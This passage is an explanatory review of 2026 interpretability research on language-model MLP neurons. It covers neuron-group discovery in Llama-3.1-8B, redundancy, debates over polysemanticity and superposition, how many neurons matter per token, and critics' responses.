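They also list several gaps. They probably missed neurons with long periods, because most of the extra errors the model made with only the 28 neurons active involved large numbers. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February. They could not find a consistent numbering for the weekdays, since Monday behaved like 5 in one experiment and 2 in another. All of these results come from one model.

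### Finding groups without choosing a task

In all these studies, the researchers chose a task and then looked for its neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, and only then asked what they do. The search has three steps:

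1. **Score the neurons.** For each of ten million prompts, taken mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, multiply each neuron's activation at the last token by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. Keep the five neurons in each layer with the largest results, ignoring sign.
2. **Build a graph.** Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than chance would predict.
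3. **Divide the graph into groups.** Use a standard algorithm for finding tightly connected groups, at six settings that range from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

The comparison with chance matters because some neurons score highly on many different prompts. If two neurons each appear on a million of the ten million prompts, they will appear together about 100,000 times even if they are unrelated. If each appears on only 10,000 prompts, they will appear together about 10 times by chance, so 200 joint appearances would be strong evidence of a connection.

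Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20 percent of prompts. They also checked that their simple score could find neurons already known to matter. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays.

A group that often appears together may still have no effect on the output, so each group had to pass three causal tests on new prompts. The tests measure the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence

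$$D=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the intervention. It is zero if nothing changes. If there were only two possible tokens and the likelier one started at 90 percent, a fall to 62 percent would give a divergence of about 0.2, and a fall to 33 percent would give about 0.7.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
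|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | Only the group | At least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The test of the layers shows that they affect the prediction. If a layer had no effect, zeroing nearly all of its neurons would not change the prediction, and almost any group of neurons left intact would look sufficient.

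### Redundancy in the "an" group

One of the groups, made up of six neurons in six different layers from layer 2 to layer 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel sound after the article "an". This differs from the function of the neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps to predict "an" itself. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75 percent. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

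Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in this article. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When they instead kept the six and zeroed nearly all the other 86,010 neurons in those layers, apart from four that are always on, the median divergence was only 0.053.

Zeroing the six neurons did more damage than zeroing almost everything in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Perhaps some of the remaining neurons push the model's output towards the wrong words when the six are not there to outweigh them.

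To see how the six neurons share the work, the researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in the six layers still at zero except for the always-on ones:

| Neurons of the group still active | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
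| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one active, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

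Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so ablating neurons individually can still identify an essential neuron.

### What it means to explain 10.3 percent of prompts

The search found thousands of groups of neurons that passed the tests. Some determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", close brackets, or complete phrases such as "each other". A 42-neuron group performs multiplication. At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of new prompts.

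Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained" because, in at least one layer, a small group of neurons accounts for most of what the MLP neurons contribute to one next-token prediction. The attention layers, the MLP neurons in all other layers, and the MLP neurons at earlier positions in the text run normally. The figure therefore does not mean that researchers understand how the model arrives at a tenth of its predictions.

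Stricter requirements lower the figure. A single group accounts for at least four layers on 8.7 percent of prompts and at least 12 layers on 3.3 percent. A group of at most 16 neurons accounts for at least one layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

As a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers but changed its combination of neurons. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3 percent of prompts, compared with about 10 percent for the real ones. The real groups did clearly better than chance, but some of their successes may be weak evidence that their neurons belong together, since each prompt gives thousands of groups a chance to pass. Choosing neurons by activation alone, without gradients, did no better than shuffling.

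The explained prompts also mostly involve fairly simple behaviour. A language model sorted the groups found at one setting into types, using examples of what changed when the researchers removed each group:

| Type of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting and code | 9.3% | 19.4% |
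| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Recall, copying and arithmetic | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Mixed or unclear | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Still, the small share for recall, copying and arithmetic suggests that the method explains much less of the behaviour people usually care about, such as recalling facts and solving problems. The choice of prompts may be part of the reason, because most tokens in ordinary text require neither.

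The remaining 90 percent of prompts may depend on large numbers of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups. The search covered only the last token, so it could not find groups that work across several positions. At each setting, the algorithm also put every neuron in just one group, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Common behaviours were easier to find than rare ones, and the results changed with the text used to build the graph. Small groups of neurons could therefore explain more of the model's behaviour than the 10.3 percent figure indicates.

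## How sparse and how mixed neurons are in current models

How much researchers can learn by tracing groups of neurons depends on how many neurons matter on a given token and how many different things each one does. By 2023, most researchers thought the typical neuron did too many unrelated things to be worth studying. Several papers and essays in October and November 2026 argued that this view was mistaken, and critics replied within weeks.

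### The evidence against neurons by 2023

The most famous mixed neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. It responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to have the same problem, and in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tried to prevent it by changing the architecture. They replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on the inputs of all the other neurons in the layer:

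$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i=z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A larger input to one neuron therefore shrinks the activations of the others. In a layer of 100 neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the rest have inputs of 0, its activation is about 1.4. If 50 neurons have inputs of 2 and the rest 0, each of the 50 has an activation of only 0.035. This almost eliminates features spread over many neurons while preserving those that have their own neuron.

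SoLU alone made the model considerably worse. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after it, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, this turns activations of 0.035 and 0 into 1 and −1, which restores the spread-out feature to full strength. In blind tests of the models with normalisation, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60 percent of neurons, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. But the researchers suspected that other features were hidden in small activations, and took this as evidence for superposition.

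The inference is indirect, because normalisation also changes the overall scale of the layer's output, which may help training for reasons unrelated to hidden features. Still, the experiment gave researchers a reason to distrust neurons that seemed to represent a single feature, because the same neuron could respond clearly to one feature at high activations and to a mix of features at low ones.

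The ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) did more to make neurons seem uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons and SAE units from their one-layer model from 0 to 14, based on how confident the rater was in an explanation, how well it fitted the unit's behaviour and how specific it was. The median SAE unit scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

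These results are poor, but they come from small or old models. A one-layer model with 512 neurons has to do everything in a single step, so its neurons may be unusually mixed. Both projects also relied heavily on the inputs that made neurons fire, and automated descriptions have improved much since then.

### Mixed neurons as offshoots of one job

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped build the case against neurons. He and Chris Olah found the InceptionV1 circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition, and he started OpenAI's neuron-description project. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread the evidence.

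Cammarata proposes that neurons become mixed because each starts by detecting one feature and acquires related ones during training, a process he calls "recursive generalization". If superposition caused the mixing instead, each neuron's combination of features would be nearly arbitrary, and knowing one feature would barely help predict the others. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training could easily have called it polysemantic.

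Cammarata also reexamined the original examples. In the InceptionV1 circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the model were storing it there for later neurons to recover. He found that no later neuron reads that combination. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his MIT Technology Review interview, reports that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

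Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size, on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, rather than a mix of unrelated concepts. This goes against the simplest version of superposition, which predicts more arbitrary mixing when neurons are scarce.

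It is less clear how much this says about language models. A language model has to handle an enormous number of rare names, phrases and facts, so it may be under more pressure to share neurons than an image classifier is. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which he estimates that:

- about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
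- about 7 percent have two related jobs;
- about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including some with trillions of parameters. These numbers treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, so a neuron whose two poles mean quite different things can still count as two clean units. Counting this way is reasonable for a gated neuron, but it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would.

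### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent depends on where one sets thresholds. For example, one neuron in his essay responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

Suppose a hypothetical neuron of the first kind fires on 1,000 passages. The strongest 100 are about the Titanic, the next 300 are about other voyages, and the remaining 600 are about steam engines. An auditor who reads only the strongest 100 will find one function. One who reads the strongest 400 may describe the same neuron as a neuron for sea voyages, and one who reads all 1,000 may count two or three functions. In small samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary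 mixtures.

He is also wary of tools that attribute too many jobs to a neuron. One tool looked only at the text before each activation, so it missed that some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat". He thinks people shouldn't rely heavily on any single score, and included one partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

The word "related" is a bigger problem than the threshold. People can connect almost any two things, and an explanation like the V shape is easy to find after the fact. It becomes convincing if it predicts new responses, such as to V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars. For language models, researchers could show judges pairs of responses from the same neuron, mixed with pairs from different neurons, and ask which pairs are related. If judges also called most of the pairs from different neurons related,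 a finding of "one main job with related offshoots" would mean little. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate but has not yet published the results.

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by focusing first on how a neuron works rather than what it means. They examine what causes the neuron to fire in each context and how later neurons use its output, and call each such pattern of causes and effects a subcircuit. They then cluster the neuron's subcircuits into modes, so that two firings belong to the same mode if they work in a similar way, even if the texts seem different.

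In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. The paper describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

This is a better definition than one based on topics, because someone else can check whether two firings have the same causes and effects. It still requires choosing how different two subcircuits must be before a clustering method separates them. A neuron with one dominant mode can also have others. If 97 percent of the Colorado neuron's effect came from Colorado, "Colorado" would be a good summary for most purposes, but it would mislead someone investigating a strange answer about a tornado.

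Some disagreement also comes from treating polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them. A neuron is polysemantic if it has no short description, while superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two neurons have activations $A+B$ and $A+2B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of two features. Both neurons are mixed, but they represent only two features, and a later layer can recover each one exactly by subtraction. Finding mixed neurons therefore does not establish superposition. And even if Cammarata is right that superposition did not cause the early examples, some neurons may still have no short description.

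### Reading a neuron's output with the J-lens

One can also define a neuron's function by what it adds to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap do. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A neuron might fire on many unrelated inputs and still do the same thing each time.

They read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens estimates a neuron's effect on the logits with later layers included, while the neuron's direct effect ignores those layers.

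For a layer $\ell$, researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at one position would change the final residual stream at that position and every later one. They average this over positions and about 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The result is one matrix per layer. For a neuron with output vector $v_i$, the scores of all the tokens are then

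$$W_U J_\ell v_i$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding uses the second as the score for "John". A neuron that writes (1, 0) has no direct effect on that score. But if later layers, on average, add half of the first coordinate to the second, the vector becomes (1, 0.5) by the end of the model. The J-lens includes this indirect effect, so it gives "John" a score of 0.5.

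With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This can be true even of neurons that look mixed. The password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel have little in common, but the neuron that responds to both adds the same name, "John", to each answer.

That neuron also shows why estimates of how mixed neurons are can differ so much. It has one function if we count what it adds to the output, but at least two if we count the kinds of text that activate it. Tigges and colleagues' method might put the two contexts in separate modes if different earlier neurons drive the neuron in each. Someone who wants to know what a neuron did in a particular answer can rely on the count based on output, but predicting when the neuron will next fire still requires knowing its inputs.

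The 1 percent figure has some weaknesses that come from the J-lens, which covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can therefore miss a second contribution that takes several words to express or has no name. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Because the lens averages over contexts, it can also miss effects that vary between them. For example, if a vector raises the score for "John" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero.

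Some of these faults can be fixed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups the activations at each layer, fits a separate matrix to each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups with poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers could repeat the count of unrelated concepts with the new lens and see whether the 1 percent changes.

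Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested that models change how they represent concepts from one layer to the next. If so, a vector that means "Dublin" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

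This makes it much easier to compare neurons in different layers. It also fits with how the residual stream works, since anything a neuron adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The J-lens exists partly to correct for changes between layers, but the two findings are compatible if those changes are mostly gradual, or if they are largest in the early layers, where the lens works least well.

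### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Even if MLP neurons are mostly clean, a model may still need superposition somewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that it is in the residual stream. Her claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

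One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, but all 458,752 neurons in the model share a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Suppose an active feature gives a neuron an input of 1, and overlapping features in the residual stream add or subtract up to 0.3. A neuron that fires only above 0.5 stays off when its feature is absent, so it doesn't pass the interference on. If the same feature is instead spread over ten neurons that each also serve other features, no single neuron can separate interference from signal, and more of the noise reaches the next layer, which adds its own. A model could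 use some neurons to correct these errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

Her remaining evidence comes from VPD, a method from Goodfire that divides a model's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If neurons were in superposition, one might expect more. The count may be too low, though, because VPD could merge mechanisms or miss rare ones.

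Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Superposition could explain this, but so could combinations of neurons that each have a clear meaning. Twenty such neurons have about a million possible combinations of on and off. If a model recalls a fact from a combination such as "Ireland" and "capital city", it does not need a neuron for every fact, and each neuron can still have a short description.

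The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in small Pythia models are harder to reconcile with her view. Each neuron fired on many unrelated word pairs, so it took several together to identify one pair. This looks very much like superposition, at least in early MLP layers. Later layers of larger models may well differ, but nobody has yet shown that these early neurons have a simpler explanation.

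Other researchers still start from the older view. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. They gave this as background to their study of a one-layer transformer and did not test it, so their statement is better evidence that researchers disagreed than evidence about current models.

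### How many neurons a model needs on each token

Even neurons that each had a single meaning would be hard to use if hundreds of thousands of them mattered for every prediction. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs by removing weak activations. In each layer, the experts that process a given token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations (about 7.8 percent) and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

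If the original loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9 percent takes it to 2.058, and perplexity rises from about 7.4 to 7.8. On average, the model predicts text almost as well as before. Strong activations account for most of the model's performance, and according to the paper, researchers can also describe them most precisely.

But the 7.8 percent figure excludes the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of neurons kept rose to about 18 percent. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons per layer, which would bring the total kept to 832 out of 4,608. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse.

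The more important limitation was that the sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai therefore fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters; 17 were dense and six were mixture-of-experts models. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed nevertheless rose in every family:

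| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share can fall while the number rises because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The falling share helps people who want to compress a model. The number matters more to someone who wants to read everything that contributed to a prediction, and 286,000 neurons per token is far more than a person could inspect.

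These numbers may overstate the difficulty. If the ranking uses activations alone, it ignores the length of each neuron's output vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.1 would rank above one with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, even though it adds less to the residual stream. A ranking that accounted for length could meet the same target with fewer neurons. The target also becomes stricter as models improve, because a 2.9 percent rise in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0 but 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. Some of the increase with model size may reflect this smaller allowance.

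The count is the number of neurons a model needs to keep its loss low, which requires preserving its probabilities for every plausible next token. Most researchers ask narrower questions. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a choice between two verb forms, because the rest of the prediction could change without affecting their score. Someone investigating one decision may therefore need only a few hundred neurons, even in a model that needs 100,000 to write normally.

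### Whether the router makes neurons look cleaner

Tigges and colleagues measured neurons inside experts, and inneratom-ai found that such neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. For example, if a neuron would respond to any indented line but its expert receives only computer code, it will look like a neuron for indented code. Part of its apparent selectivity comes from the router, which may also be true of the neurons in Herbst and colleagues' probing experiments.

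In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from looking at a narrow group of tokens, and the router's learned choices seem to add only a little.

The neurons may still be readable. The router is part of the model, so a neuron that receives only code works only on code. But the result weakens the case for generalizing from expert neurons to neurons in general, since a dense model has no router and its neurons process every token. inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the sorting may matter less there. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is unaffected because that model is dense.

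### Whether weak activations matter

Both the essay and the companion paper focus mainly on strong activations. Cammarata thinks researchers should generally trust the range each neuron has learned to use rather than apply one percentile to all neurons. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the top and bottom 3 percent of each neuron's range. Their ablation is strong evidence that weak activations matter little on average in ordinary text.

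A small rise in average loss can hide large rises on a few tokens. With an original loss of 2.0, a 2.9 percent rise could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. A rise of 5.8 reduces the probability of a correct token from 33 percent to about 0.1 percent. If those tokens were the decisive steps in a calculation, or determined whether a model refuses a request, the weak activations would matter a great deal. Reporting how the rise in loss is distributed across tokens would help to tell these cases apart.

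The choice of text raises a similar problem. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Results on familiar text may be little help with that, so the post asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. It suggests a simple standard, which is whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt. It also lists kinds of text on which the results might fail:

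- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process with hidden states;
- random words strung together;
- "glitch tokens" and other sequences that make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

These tests are sensible, especially since Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. Tigges and colleagues partly answered the objection by writing new text to activate neurons, but they wrote it to fit the descriptions. A jailbreak is more likely to activate neurons in combinations, or at strengths, that no description mentions.

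Weak activations clearly do not hold most of what a model needs to predict ordinary text, so the suspicion that Elhage and colleagues had about SoLU remains open only in a narrower form. These activations may still hold something that matters on the rare inputs that safety researchers care about most. The most direct test would be to set them to zero on those inputs.

### From readable neurons to an understood model

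The most prominent criticisms are less about whether neurons are readable than about how much follows if they are. As *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* recounts, some readers greeted Cammarata's essay as a major moment in the history of science, while three well-known researchers were much cooler:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it mostly a hunch, and thinks that the underlying problems are as hard as before.
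- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01 percent, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but said that it does little to change the overall outlook for interpretability.

All three responded to the essay in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their experiments in November. Potts's complaint about a hunch is fair for the essay's estimates, which come from preliminary audits, but applies much less to the companion paper. His other complaint does not depend on how good the evidence about single neurons is.

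Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things. The 90 percent is the share of neuron poles with one main job. A person could know the job of every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons interact to produce an answer. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so almost 900 billion pairs of neurons could affect each other, not counting the attention layers. Hilton's number can hardly be precise, since there is no agreed unit for "inner workings", but his point about the size of the gap is reasonable.

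The connections may also be harder to read than the neurons. Turner and colleagues explain that a low-dimensional residual stream forces the connections between units into superposition, even when the units are perfectly clear. Two units in different layers can have a strong connection in the weights but never be active on the same text, because the direction one writes to happens to overlap with the direction the other reads. Anthropic researchers found that many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. If Linsefors is right that superposition is confined to the residual stream, this problem remains even though the neurons are clear.

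Researchers who trace circuits get around this problem by studying only the connections that are active on a given prompt. This works for explaining a single answer, but it does not achieve what Turner and colleagues describe as the ambitious goal of reading a network like a computer program and knowing what it would do in every context.

Nanda's reaction probably reflects a judgement about that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. A researcher who judges methods by how well they solve such problems has little reason to care whether the units are neurons or SAE units unless switching improves the results. Shone and Dunlap's safety experiments are more relevant by this standard. In those experiments, neurons did about as well as trained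 methods at steering but usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Cammarata has conceded part of this. According to the same news summary, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. His strongest argument is that a researcher who can start from the model's own neurons does not have to train a second network and then worry about what it left out. That saves work even if Hilton is right about how little anyone understands so far.
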